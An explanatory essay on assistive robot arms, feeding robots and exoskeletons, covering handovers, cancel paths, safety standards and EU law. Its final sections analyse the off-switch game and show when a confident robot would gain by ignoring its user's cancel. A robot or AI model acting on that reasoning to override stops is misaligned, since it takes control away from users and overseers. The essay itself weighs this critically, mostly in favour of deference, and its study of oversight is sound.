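| The user lifts with at least 80% of the object's weight, and at least 0.5 newtons | 65.0% | Drops light objects and keeps hold of heavy ones |
| The user resists small movements both up and down | 97.5% | Sometimes takes too long to check |

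The three rules failed 39, 42 and 3 times in 120 handovers each. The load rule released some objects too early and held others too long, because the same behaviour means different things with different objects. A slight upward nudge exceeds the whole weight of a toothbrush, so the robot dropped it. With a heavy object, people took hold and waited for the robot to release it, but they never lifted hard enough, and some gave up.

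Under the third rule, once someone touches the object, the robot moves it up and down within a range of about 2 centimetres and measures how the person pushes back. A hand that brushes the object from below resists only when the object moves down, while a firm grasp resists in both directions. The robot lets go once it is 99% confident that the person can exert a force of at least half the object's weight, as well as 0.5 newtons both upwards and downwards.

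Half the weight may be too low a standard for people with weak arms. A user who can lift only 3 newtons would pass the test with the 5-newton cup and then be unable to hold it. A designer could require the full weight, but the robot would then refuse more handovers. A spasm could also pass the test, since a clenched hand resists in every direction. The test shows that the user has a grip on the cup but not that they are ready to take it, so with hot tea the robot should probably wait for a command as well.

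Participants rated the 1-newton rule slightly better than the probing method on both workload and usability, although it failed in about a third of handovers. It was the easiest rule to satisfy, and dropping a pill box in a laboratory has little consequence.

People also differ in how they take an object from a robot. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, asked 68 people who had never physically interacted with the robot to take objects from it repeatedly. The robot let go at a pull of 3 newtons, but nobody had told the participants this. Some pulled straight away, some pulled harder only when nothing happened, and some just held the object, with a few telling the robot to release it. Forty-eight of the 68 changed their behaviour during the session, and 27 of those switched between pulling and not pulling at all. A robot that adapted to someone's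 first attempt could therefore respond wrongly to later ones.

If nobody pulled hard enough within ten seconds of the request, Khanna and colleagues' robot opened its gripper anyway. This was safe because the gripper had a wide base that kept the object from falling. A robot holding a cup in an ordinary gripper should put the cup back on the table instead.

### What a transfer of control needs

Handing over control can fail in the same two ways as handing over an object. A robot may stop guiding a movement before the user has taken over, or keep guiding it afterwards. To avoid both failures, a transfer needs a defined trigger, a signal that both sides recognise, a moment at which exactly one side is responsible for the movement, and a fallback if the receiver doesn't respond.

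The simplest trigger is a command. Nanavati and colleagues' feeding robot waits for a command between stages by default, but users can let its camera trigger some stages instead. The arm then approaches as soon as the camera detects a face at the expected distance, even if the user doesn't want a bite.

*WAFFLE* describes a trigger based on signs that the user is ready for a bite. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat pick up chewing, talking and head movements, and software estimates how many seconds remain until the next bite. The robot advances when the estimate falls below a threshold, typically six seconds, and stops when the estimate rises back above it. The estimates were off by 2.8 seconds on average, hardly better than the 3.3 seconds from guessing the mean time for every bite. Even so, 13 of 15 people eating alone said the bites came at the right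 time, compared with nine when they had to open their mouths as a signal. An error does little harm here because the robot can pause and continue at any point. During conversation, only eight of the 15 found the timing right, and one complained that the robot was "smothering me with food".

Signals have to suit the setting too. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot that feeds its users, gives them drinks and wipes their mouths. By default, the user confirms they are ready, the robot says "Please open your mouth when ready", and it begins its final approach when the user's mouth opens. One of the two people with motor impairments who helped design the robot couldn't rely on this signal around other people, because talking would trigger the approach, so he created his own signal of holding his mouth open for longer.

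The safest rule for responsibility is the same as for the cup: whoever has control keeps it until the other side has accepted it. The robot should therefore hold the arm still until the user's first command arrives. If it stops guiding the arm and then asks the user to take over, nobody is in control while the user works out what to do. After the handover, the robot must still support the arm's weight and check for collisions, so the user takes over only the choice of movement.

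Some devices build the distinction into their motor control. In Catalán and colleagues' arm exoskeleton, a "robot-in-charge" program drives the joints to set positions, and a "patient-in-charge" program controls their torque. Separate software prevents the user from triggering an arm movement and a hand movement at the same time, so a stray brain signal can't open the hand while the arm is carrying a cup.

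A robot's fallback when the user gives no input depends on what the lack of input could mean. Jenamani and colleagues' robot picks up the next piece of food if the user presses nothing for ten seconds, but doesn't bring the food to the mouth without confirmation. This is sensible because an unwanted piece of food on a fork harms nobody. The robot in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) places the fork inside the mouth and waits 1.5 seconds for a bite, which it recognises by a force above 0.3 newtons. If it detects no bite, it withdraws. The user can refuse the food by doing nothing, though someone who bites slowly might want a longer wait.

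### When the user misjudges who is in control

Mode confusion occurs when the user is wrong about who is controlling the robot, or about what their own controls currently do. If the user and the robot each wait for the other to act, nothing happens, as when Khanna and colleagues' participants held an object and waited for a robot that was waiting for them to pull. If the user thinks they are in control but the robot is, the arm moves unexpectedly. If the user wrongly thinks the robot is in control, they may relax during a movement they are supposed to be steering.

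Interfaces with few inputs make this more likely. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020), some participants steered a robot arm with three switches around the head. The back switch cycled through seven modes, and the side switches moved the arm one way or the other in the current mode. Someone who presses the back switch one time too many has to press it six more times to get back to the mode they wanted. If they don't notice the extra press, the switch they expect to move the cup sideways may tilt it.

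Software can choose the mode for the user, but this can make the robot harder to predict. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which software kept changing which movements the controls produced, to suit the task. People switched modes less often, but they didn't finish sooner or report less workload. They found the changing controls confusing and had trouble predicting what the robot would do next, whereas with manual control they could remember where each function was. *Exploring AI-enhanced Shared Control for an Assistive Robotic Arm* concludes that users of such software must understand its choices, have the final say and be prepared for mistakes.

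Feeding robots can confuse people when the meaning of a gesture changes. After participants in the *WAFFLE* study had stopped the fork by opening their mouths in anticipation, the researchers changed the robot for a later test with two people with motor impairments, so that it always completed its approach once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This kept an open mouth from stopping the fork at that distance, but it also meant that talking or turning away no longer stopped it. If a robot ignores these cues close to the face, its user needs a separate way to cancel there and needs to know that the cues no longer work.

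### Cues that show who is in control

A robot can announce a transfer by sound, light, vibration or motion. Sound works even when the user is looking elsewhere. Participants liked the spoken cues of Koczy and colleagues' robotic hand, such as "grasped", rating them 6.14 out of 7, above its other features. The study didn't test whether the cues reduced mistakes. Speech also interferes with conversation, so a short tone may be better at a dinner with friends.

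A light is quieter but easy to miss. Jenamani and colleagues put one on the robot's camera mount to alert users who might be watching television. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* describes a more detailed visual cue, arrows in smart glasses that show how the arm is about to move. Arrows can prevent a mistaken command, whereas users who see only a light indicating who is in control have to work out what will happen next.

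Vibration could help someone in a noisy room if the device touches skin that still has feeling. A pulse can't carry much detail, and on a motorised device the user has to tell it apart from the motors' own vibration, so it best suits a single message such as "you have control now".

A robot's motion can also be a cue, even when nobody designed it as one. Li and colleagues' robot was probing to measure forces, but one participant thought it was purposely letting the object touch their hand and giving them time to find a good grip. Motion is a risky cue near the face, though, because the user may mistake a small signalling movement for the start of an approach.

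The strongest evidence that cues change behaviour comes from *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, where corrections dropped when cues showed the robot's goal, though not who had control. A similar study of transfers of control would compare how often people gave a command in the wrong mode, or waited while the robot was waiting for them, with and without each cue.

### Starting again after a cancel

The robot should wait for a new command before resuming a cancelled action. Silence is weak evidence that the user is ready, since a user who is still coughing may be unable to signal.

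After a completed bite or sip, Jenamani and colleagues' robot counts down ten seconds and then repeats the task unless the user intervenes. This saves effort during a meal, but if the robot used the same countdown after the user cancelled a task, it would soon restart what they had just refused. Users may also want much longer breaks. The man who tested Nanavati and colleagues' robot at home said that, without researchers present, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another.

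How long the robot should wait before acting depends on who proposes the action. If the user asks for it again, the robot should respond almost immediately, after a delay just long enough to ignore an accidental double press. If the software proposes it, the robot should wait much longer. Mouchoux and colleagues' sequential scheme switched its automation back on after 1.5 seconds, which may suit adjusting the angle of a prosthetic wrist but is far too short for a coughing fit.

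Some users will still want a robot that offers again by itself, because giving commands tires them. The robot could double the wait after each refusal. Suppose the user talks to a friend for five minutes and refuses every offer. At fixed ten-second intervals, they would have to refuse about 30 times. With waits of 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds, they would refuse four times, and the next offer would come just after the conversation ended. The robot should make each offer with a sound or a light, without moving the arm.

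To avoid repeating a mistake, the software also has to change its estimate of what the user wants. Suppose it gives a 90% probability to the cup and 10% to the phone, reaches for the cup, and the user cancels. If the software ignores the cancel, the cup is still at 90% and the arm will head for it again. Suppose instead that users cancel 5% of the actions they want and 80% of those they don't. By Bayes' rule:

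probability of the cup = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 36%

The phone is now the better guess. But if this user often coughs and cancels 30% of the actions they want, the cup stays at 77%. A cancel can therefore mean either that the robot chose the wrong object or that it chose the right one at a bad moment.

Asking users why they cancelled is more reliable than guessing. Once the arm is still, the interface could offer "not now", which would keep the goal and wait; "not this", which would rule out the object until the user asked for it; and "not that way", which would keep the object but change the path. The question should be optional, because someone who has just cancelled may not be able to answer it. Without an answer, the robot would keep waiting.

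### One bite, from offer to wait

The rules for triggers, signals and cancels fit together in a state diagram, which lists the states a robot can be in and what moves it from one to another. For one bite of food, it could have five states:

1. Offer. The arm holds the food near the plate and plays a short sound. A command from the user starts the approach. If the user does nothing, the arm stays where it is. After a cancel, it returns the food to the plate and waits.
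2. Approach. The robot brings the fork to about 10 centimetres from the mouth, stops, and asks for the user's chosen signal. The signal lets it cover the remaining distance and begin the transfer. If none comes within ten seconds, the robot withdraws. A cancel stops the arm at any point, and the robot then withdraws.
3. Transfer. The fork stays at the mouth and yields if the user pushes it. The robot withdraws after a bite, after a set time without one, or after a cancel.
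4. Withdraw. The arm backs away along a path that the software has checked. At arm's length from the face, it starts to wait. A cancel stops it where it is until the user gives another command.
5. Wait. The arm stays still. A fresh command leads to another offer.

If the user faints during the approach or the transfer, the robot withdraws by itself. In the other states, the arm stays away from the face or is already withdrawing. A bite sensor error also does little harm, because the fork withdraws whether or not the sensor detects a bite. The user may lose a piece of food and have to ask for it again.

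Automatic repetition complicates the last state. A user may want the next offer to come automatically after a completed bite but not after a cancel, and the arm is in the same position in both cases. The software therefore needs two waiting states, and the user needs to be able to tell which one the robot is in. Otherwise, someone who has cancelled may not know whether the arm is about to offer another bite.

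## Keeping the cancel path working when the robot's software fails

A cancel command should not depend on the component it has to stop. If the program moving a cup of tea towards a wheelchair user's mouth freezes, a cancel command that needs that program to respond will fail.

Robots that run learned policies are especially vulnerable to this problem. A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. The network often runs on an ordinary computer alongside camera drivers, wireless software and an operating system, and any of these can freeze.

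### Two routes for one button press

Suppose the user cancels by pressing a wireless button under one finger. In the simpler design, the cancel is a message to the program that runs the policy:

1. The button sends a radio message to the arm's computer.
2. The operating system puts the message in a queue.
3. The program finishes calculating the next stretch of movement, then checks the queue and finds the cancel.
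4. The program tells the motor controllers, the small processors that drive the joints, to brake the arm and hold it still.

This can be slow even when everything works. If the policy plans half a second of movement at a time and the program checks for messages only between plans, a cup moving at 0.2 metres per second can travel another 10 centimetres after the user cancels.

In the safer design, the cancel bypasses the program:

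1. The button sends its message to a safety controller, a separate processor that does nothing except watch for cancels and faults.
2. The safety controller orders the motor controllers to brake and hold, and they stop accepting commands from the program.
3. If the joints are still moving after a set time, the safety controller cuts the motors' power and the brakes clamp.
4. The safety controller informs the program, so that the policy doesn't try to resume the movement later.

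Without further safeguards, the two designs respond to faults like this:

| Fault | Cancel goes through the program | Cancel has its own path |
|---|---|---|
| Program freezes | Cancel waits in the queue | Arm stops |
| Wireless link drops | Cancel never arrives | Cancel never arrives |
| Button's battery dies | Button sends nothing | Button sends nothing |
| Button's contact sticks | Button sends nothing | Button sends nothing |
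| Joint's position sensor sticks | Arm may not brake properly | Arm loses power and its brakes clamp, if a second sensor shows that the joint is still moving |

While the program is frozen, the arm's movement depends on the last command it received. If the program sends target positions, the arm stops at the latest one. If it sends speeds, the motor controllers may keep the arm moving at the last one, and at 20 centimetres per second a cup 30 centimetres away would reach the user's mouth in 1.5 seconds.

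A stuck joint sensor is dangerous because its reading doesn't change when the joint moves, so the motor controller may push harder. A command to hold still doesn't help because the reading already shows the joint as still. If the arm's own battery dies, however, the brakes hold the arm still in both designs.

A separate cancel path still works when the program freezes, but not when the button is dead. Handling a dead button requires a way to detect a missing signal.

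### Stopping when a signal goes missing

A watchdog timer is a countdown that a program has to keep resetting. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the safety controller stops the arm without waiting for the user. With a countdown of 50 milliseconds, the cup travels 1 centimetre before the arm starts to brake.

The watchdog timer is safer if it is reset only when the policy has produced a new command from a new camera image. A background routine can keep resetting the timer after the policy has frozen, and the watchdog would then miss the failure. A watchdog also can't detect a policy that runs on time but takes the cup to the wrong place, so the user still needs a cancel.

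A heartbeat is a short signal that a device sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. A wireless cancel button might send ten a second. If several in a row failed to arrive, because of a flat battery or a lost link, the safety controller would stop the arm. The European Union's new machinery safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires something of this kind, because a failed wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation.

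The difficulty is that some radio messages go missing when nothing is wrong. Suppose 1% of heartbeats vanish at random and the arm runs for four hours a day, which is 144,000 heartbeats. The number that must go missing in a row before the arm stops then makes a large difference:

| Missed heartbeats before a stop | Delay | Distance at 0.2 m/s | Unneeded stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 4 cm | 14 a day |
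| 3 | 0.3 s | 6 cm | 1 a week |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 8 cm | 1 every two years |

Real losses tend to come in bursts, for example when someone stands between the button and the receiver, so unneeded stops would be more common than this.

A cable can do the same job more simply. In fail-safe wiring, a small current flows through the cancel switch all the time, and pressing the switch interrupts the current, which stops the arm. A cut cable or a loose plug also stops the arm this way. If pressing the switch completed the circuit instead, the arm would behave the same in daily use, but a broken cable would disable the switch without anyone noticing.

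Fail-safe wiring still can't detect a contact that has stuck shut. Designers therefore put two contacts in the switch, each with its own circuit, and either one can stop the arm. If only one opens when the user presses the switch, the safety controller detects that the other has failed and prevents the arm from restarting until someone repairs the fault. This redundancy doesn't protect against a single event that disables both contacts, such as a drink spilling into the switch.

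Many users of these robots can't press a switch, so their cancel has to rely on some software. A sideways glance, for example, cancels a movement only after a program has recognised it. That program can at least run on its own small processor, with its own watchdog, and send its result straight to the safety controller. A loose electrode beside the eye can produce the same flat signal as a user staring straight ahead, so the interface should keep measuring how well each electrode touches the skin and treat poor contact as a missing heartbeat signal.

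### Limits the policy can't exceed

Since any cancel path can fail, designers should also limit how much harm the arm can do when nobody can stop it. The motor controllers can enforce a maximum speed regardless of the policy's output. If a faulty policy outputs 1 metre per second and the limit is 0.2, a cup 30 centimetres from the user takes 1.5 seconds to reach them instead of 0.3.

They can limit force the same way, by capping the torque each joint may use beyond what it needs to hold up the arm and the cup.

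A lower speed limit near the face is harder to enforce because it depends on where the face is. If a camera program on the main computer supplies that position, the limit fails when the program does. A cruder method is to define a fixed zone around the wheelchair's headrest and calculate from the joint angles whether the gripper is inside it. The zone has to cover everywhere the user might lean, so the arm will sometimes slow down unnecessarily.

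The EU regulation applies a similar idea to machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and neither the machine nor its operator may change safety settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot that learns its user's preferences could therefore change its route to the mouth, but it could not exceed a speed limit on which the user's safety depends.

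### Finding a fault before the user needs to cancel

Because a broken cancel path can go unnoticed until the user needs it, it matters how often someone tests it. Suppose a path with no self-checks breaks once in 100,000 hours of use on average, and the robot runs for four hours a day, or 1,460 hours a year. If someone tests the path once a year, a fault will go unnoticed for half a year on average, and the share of time for which the user has no working cancel is:

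1,460 / (2 × 100,000) = 0.73%

With a test every day, the share falls to 0.002%.

Safety controllers can run many tests by themselves. They can interrupt the current in each circuit for a moment too short to stop the arm and check that the change registers at the other end. They can also apply a joint's brake and have the motor push gently against it.

Only the user can test the whole cancel path, because it includes their own signal. Each morning, the arm could make a small movement well away from the user, prompt them to cancel it, and stay away from their face until they had done so. This would also give users practice with a command they may rarely use and show whether their signal had become slower or weaker. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to make such tests possible "where applicable".

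### What a performance level means for one user

Engineers grade the reliability of stop functions using ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. Its five performance levels, from a to e, each correspond to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to work when needed, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

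The upper limit for level d is one failure in a million hours. For a robot in use for four hours a day:

1,460 hours a year × 0.000001 failures an hour = 0.00146 failures a year

That is one failure every 685 years. In a group of 10,000 such robots, however, about 15 would fail each year. The other levels convert in the same way:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure at four hours a day | Failures a year in 10,000 robots, at most |
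|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 7 to 68 years | 1,460 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 68 to 228 years | 146 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 228 to 685 years | 44 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 685 to 6,850 years | 15 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 6,850 to 68,500 years | 1.5 |

For comparison, KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists a failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour as one of the options allowed by the revised standard for industrial robots. At four hours of use a day, that limit equals one failure in about 1,550 years.

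These rates describe random hardware failures. A programming error has no such rate because it makes the program fail every time the same conditions occur. For software, the standard mainly sets requirements for how engineers write and test it, which is one more reason to keep a large neural network out of the cancel path.

A high performance level can also give a false impression of how well the user can stop the robot. Suppose a user cancels once a day by glancing sideways, and the interface misses 5.7% of glances, as it did for start commands in Crea and colleagues' exoskeleton study. It would miss about 21 cancels a year. Upgrading the circuits behind it from level d to level e would prevent at most one failure about every 760 years. A second signal or a slower arm would help this user far more.

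### When an unneeded stop does harm

Watchdogs, heartbeats and fail-safe wiring all stop the robot for some harmless faults. An unneeded stop is a nuisance when an arm is carrying a cup across a table, but it may make the user fall when a leg exoskeleton is in mid-step.

Whether stopping at every fault is safer depends on how often stops are unneeded and how often a stop causes an injury. Stopping prevents more injuries than it causes as long as:

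unneeded stops per real fault < (chance of injury if the robot carries on / chance of injury from a stop) − 1

Suppose half of all real faults would injure the user if the robot carried on. If one stop in 1,000 causes an injury, as might be true of the arm over the table, stopping is worthwhile with up to 499 unneeded stops for every real fault. That limit falls to 1.5 unneeded stops if one stop in five causes an injury, as might happen if the exoskeleton locked its joints in mid-step.

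Fitting three sensors and stopping the exoskeleton only when two agree can reduce unneeded stops. Suppose each sensor independently raises a false alarm once in 1,000 steps, and the wearer takes 2,000 steps a day. The exoskeleton will stop unnecessarily about six times a day if any one sensor can stop it, but only about once every five and a half months if two have to agree. The extra sensors add cost and weight, and a real fault has to show up on two of them before the exoskeleton reacts.

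Making the stop itself less dangerous also helps. A leg exoskeleton could carry a second, simpler computer with its own small battery. The wearer's cancel would go to this computer instead of to a switch that cuts the power. The computer would only have to finish the current step and keep the wearer standing, without running the learned policy or planning a route. The cancel path would still be independent, but it would have to include enough working machinery to complete a movement.

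Under the EU regulation, an emergency stop has to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may trigger protective movements where necessary. Manufacturers can leave out the stop if it wouldn't lessen the risk, for instance because it would prevent the special measures needed to deal with the danger. If the power is cut, no moving part may fall, and neither may anything the machine is holding. It is less clear how this rule applies to a person the machine is holding up, though the regulation's general ban on hazardous situations after a power failure would cover them.

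### Which rules apply to which robots

Which standard applies depends largely on what the manufacturer sells the robot for. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), or ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and "physical assistant" robots. IEC 80601-2-78, which the IEC (2024) last amended in March of that year, covers medical robots that physically interact with patients to support or restore impaired movement. An arm that fetches drinks could fall under ISO 13482 if its maker markets it as a household aid, or under the IEC standard if its maker markets it as compensation for paralysis.

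ISO 13850 sets out general principles for emergency stops on machinery. In the United States, the FDA's *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (2015) created special controls for powered exoskeletons, listed in 21 CFR 890.3480. Special controls are requirements specific to one type of device. The EU has the machinery regulation and the AI Act, whose rule on human oversight appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

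| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves out | Edition or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; service robots more widely in the new edition | Medical and industrial robots | 2014, with a second edition in final approval |
| IEC 80601-2-78 | Medical robots for impaired movement | Prosthetic limbs, electric wheelchairs, personal care robots | 2019, amended 2024, with a second edition in development |
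| ISO 13850 | Emergency stops on most machinery | Hand-held machines, and machines where a stop wouldn't lessen the risk | 2015 |
| 21 CFR 890.3480 | Prescription leg exoskeletons | Arm exoskeletons, feeding arms, extra limbs | In effect since March 2015 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Other AI systems; machinery gets separate rules | From 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices |
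| EU machinery regulation | Most powered machines | Machines built for temporary laboratory research, among others | From 20 January 2027 |

The new edition of ISO 13482 may be very close to publication. ISO lists it as a final draft, while *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar from the testing company Intertek, already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026".

Both the machinery regulation and the AI Act can affect a medical robot in Europe. If a medical device is also machinery, EU medical device law requires it to meet the machinery requirements wherever they are more specific than that law's own.

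In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 of the AI Act to August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. It also stopped the article from applying directly to machinery, and the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation by the same date. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this change was long contentious.

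Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. AI inside a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and an outside body must assess the product. The amended definition of a safety component excludes software that only adds convenience or automation, unless its failure would endanger someone. A policy that moves a fork towards a person's face would probably count as a safety component, because its failure could endanger that person. Article 14 would still not apply to some powered prosthetic hands, because they belong to the lowest class of medical device, which manufacturers assess themselves.

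The machinery regulation also gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned software out of the cancel path. According to the European Parliament's summary, outside assessment is compulsory for machinery that uses self-evolving machine learning to ensure a safety function. A wired switch and a simple safety controller don't trigger that requirement.

### Can the user stop it alone?

None of the three laws clearly requires a cancel function that a disabled user can operate without help. The published summaries of ISO 13482 and IEC 80601-2-78 don't mention one either, and ISO 13850 covers stops triggered by a single human action, regardless of who performs it.

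The US rule requires manufacturers to test manual override controls "if present", so it doesn't oblige them to provide any. FindLaw's copy of the regulation, current as of January 2025, has the same wording. After training, the clinician, the user and the companion must all be able to use every safety feature, which on a strict reading includes a cancel control if the device has one. A manufacturer could still comply by fitting no cancel control and relying on a companion to catch the wearer.

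Article 14 is more explicit about stopping. The people responsible for oversight must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure, but those people need not include the user. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act expects the "deployer", the organisation or person operating the system, to arrange part of the oversight. A care home that runs a feeding robot is a deployer and might assign oversight to its staff. Someone who uses the same robot privately at home isn't a deployer under the Act's definition.

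The machinery regulation comes closest, requiring an emergency stop with quickly accessible controls and an interface adapted to the operators' foreseeable characteristics. Designers must allow for differences in operators' strength and stamina, and avoid demanding more force than an operator can exert. They must also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is hard to reconcile with a robot that the user starts and then has to watch throughout a meal in case they need to veto its actions.

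Together, these requirements would make it hard to justify selling people with paralysed hands a feeding arm whose only stop is a push button. But this depends on who counts as the operator. If the instructions name a caregiver, not the user, as the operator, a button within the caregiver's reach may be enough, even though the caregiver may be looking away when the user starts to cough.

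## Whether the user's cancel should always win

Suppose a robotic arm is bringing its user a cup of tea they asked for ten seconds ago, and the user cancels. Most people would say that the arm should stop, even though the path is clear, the cup is level, and the robot can detect no problem. It is less obvious that a robot should obey every cancel, including accidental ones and ones that would make the user fall.

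### The argument for an absolute cancel

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The robot's motion acts on the user's body, and people are entitled to decide what happens to their own bodies.
- The robot may have misread the user's goal.
- The user knows things that the robot doesn't, for instance that they feel sick.
- Therefore, the robot should always comply with a cancel.

The premises about misreading and knowledge would weaken if robots improved, because a cancel would add little information if the arm was already right 999 times in 1,000. The premise about the body would not weaken, because people can put down a cup they are holding in their own hand for a bad reason or for no reason, and an arm that could be cancelled only for a good reason would give its user less freedom than that.

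Suppose a user accidentally hits the cancel switch while reaching for a napkin. The user hasn't decided to stop the arm, but the arm can't distinguish an accidental press from a deliberate one. It should stop first and then ask whether the user meant to cancel, because stopping delays the user by only a few seconds, while continuing to move while asking would delay every deliberate cancel.

A spasm can close the user's hand on the cancel switch when they don't mean to cancel. Stopping the robot is still sensible, since a hand that jerks near a hot cup is a hazard even if the user wants to keep drinking. But stopping every time is a bigger problem for someone whose spasms hit the switch every minute, because they might never finish a drink.

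A confused user is a harder case. A person with dementia may cancel because they don't recognise the arm and are afraid of it. The robot's software may have better information about the next movement, but the person knows they are frightened and still has the right to decide what goes into their mouth. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, which discusses a home-care robot called ROB-IN, concludes that such robots should not act paternalistically without human supervision. That seems right for a drink, because a caregiver can try again later. There is less time if the person is about to fall out of a chair. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* cites a warning against robots that disregard people's autonomy to prevent such falls, but argues that absolute freedom doesn't make sense there either.

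When the wearer of a leg exoskeleton cancels in mid-step, all three premises hold, but freezing could make the wearer fall. The argument is unclear about what it means to "comply" with the cancel. The wearer wants the exoskeleton to stop walking them forwards, and it can do that by putting the foot down before it stops.

The user's right to decide about their own body is the weakest reason to obey a cancel when the danger is to someone else. Suppose a worker's extra arm is holding a ceiling panel above a colleague, and a cancel would open its hand. The worker's right doesn't cover dropping the panel on the colleague. The arm could instead respond to the cancel by holding the panel still, but holding still isn't always safe. If an arm is moving a pan of hot oil away from a child, stopping halfway leaves the pan within the child's reach.

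### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the premises about misreading and knowledge. It analyses a robot that aims only to do what its user values but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act straight away, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait, which gives the user a chance to switch it off. A robot that ignores cancels is in effect acting straight away.

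Suppose that bringing the tea is worth +1 to the user with a probability of 0.8, and −5 with a probability of 0.2, perhaps because they are about to choke. Being off is worth 0. The robot's options then have these expected values:

Act: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2

Defer to a user who always judges correctly: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Defer to a user who errs 10% of the time: 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (−5) = 0.62

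The user who errs stops one good action in ten and allows one bad action in ten, but the robot still does much better by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a user who judges perfectly is never worse than acting on its own, however confident the robot is, because such a user stops only harmful actions.

A confident robot with an imperfect user is different:

| | Action is good with probability 0.8 | Action is good with probability 0.99 |
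|---|---|---|
| Act | −0.2 | 0.94 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Defer to a user who errs 10% of the time | 0.62 | 0.886 |

At 99% confidence, the robot gains 0.054 by not deferring. With these payoffs, not deferring is better once its confidence exceeds about 97.8%. At 99%, this holds even if the user catches every bad action but still stops one good one in ten, since deferring would then be worth 0.891, compared with 0.94 for not deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that a robot with an imperfectly rational user will keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain about what the user wants.

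This argument for letting very accurate robots ignore their users depends on the robot's confidence being justified. Suppose the software estimates the probability at 99% when it is really 80%. Ignoring the user then loses 0.82 per action, about 15 times what it gains when the 99% is correct. If the software is this overconfident in more than about one situation in 16, deferring to the user is better. Software can easily be this overconfident when its list of possible goals is incomplete, as with the version of Belsare and colleagues' arm that kept pulling people towards the wrong objects.

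The payoffs also leave out how the user feels when they cancel and the robot carries on. When the user of the 99% robot cancels, there is still an 11 in 12 chance that the tea would do them good, so carrying on is worth 0.5 on average, or half the value of a good sip. If being overruled about their own mouth is bad enough for the user to outweigh that 0.5, the robot should comply even at 99%. This is one way to include the premise about the body in the calculation, though someone who regards control over their body as a right would object to putting a number on it at all.

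The off-switch game applies less well to accidental cancels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a user's decision to press the switch is informative because it depends on how good the robot's action is, while a lightning strike that disables the robot is not informative. A spasm is more like the lightning strike, so the game gives no reason to defer to it, but a robot that can't recognise a spasm has to treat it as a cancel.

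### When being off is worse than carrying on

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of being off at 0 for convenience, since only the differences between outcomes matter. Zero is also a fairly good description of the value of stopping a robot arm above a table, but not of stopping a leg exoskeleton in mid-step.

Suppose an exoskeleton is walking its wearer towards the kitchen. As before, carrying on is worth +1 with a probability of 0.8 and −5 with a probability of 0.2, but a cancel now freezes the joints and causes a fall worth −20. If the wearer notices every bad walk and cancels it, the expected value is:

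0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−20) = −3.2

In this example, an exoskeleton that ignored its wearer would score −0.2, so being able to cancel leaves a wearer who judges the walk perfectly worse off. A wearer who also took the fall into account would never cancel.

Now suppose a cancel makes the exoskeleton finish the step and stand still, with a penalty of 0.5 for the delay and inconvenience. Deferring to the same wearer is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. For a wearer who errs 10% of the time, it is worth 0.49, still far better than −0.2. Designers therefore have to build a good safe state before a user's cancel is worth obeying.

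### Obedience when the robot's model is wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game covers a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that learns its user's preferences from many orders. If its model of the user is correct, the learning robot does at least as well on average, and it does better unless the user always gives the best possible order. Any one order may be a mistake, but the robot can infer what the user wants from many orders together. It does better by obeying less. As it learns, it follows fewer of the user's mistaken orders, until it obeys only when the order is the best one.

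The advantage can disappear if the model leaves out something the user cares about. Suppose a feeding arm's software scores its options only by how close they bring the cup to the mouth. Approaching scores +1, holding still scores 0, and retreating scores −1. If the user likes the cup close, approaching is best, and if they dislike it, retreating is best. Holding still is never better than both, however strong the preference. The arm would therefore always treat "stop there" as a mistake, even though a user in the middle of a conversation may want the cup to stay where it is.

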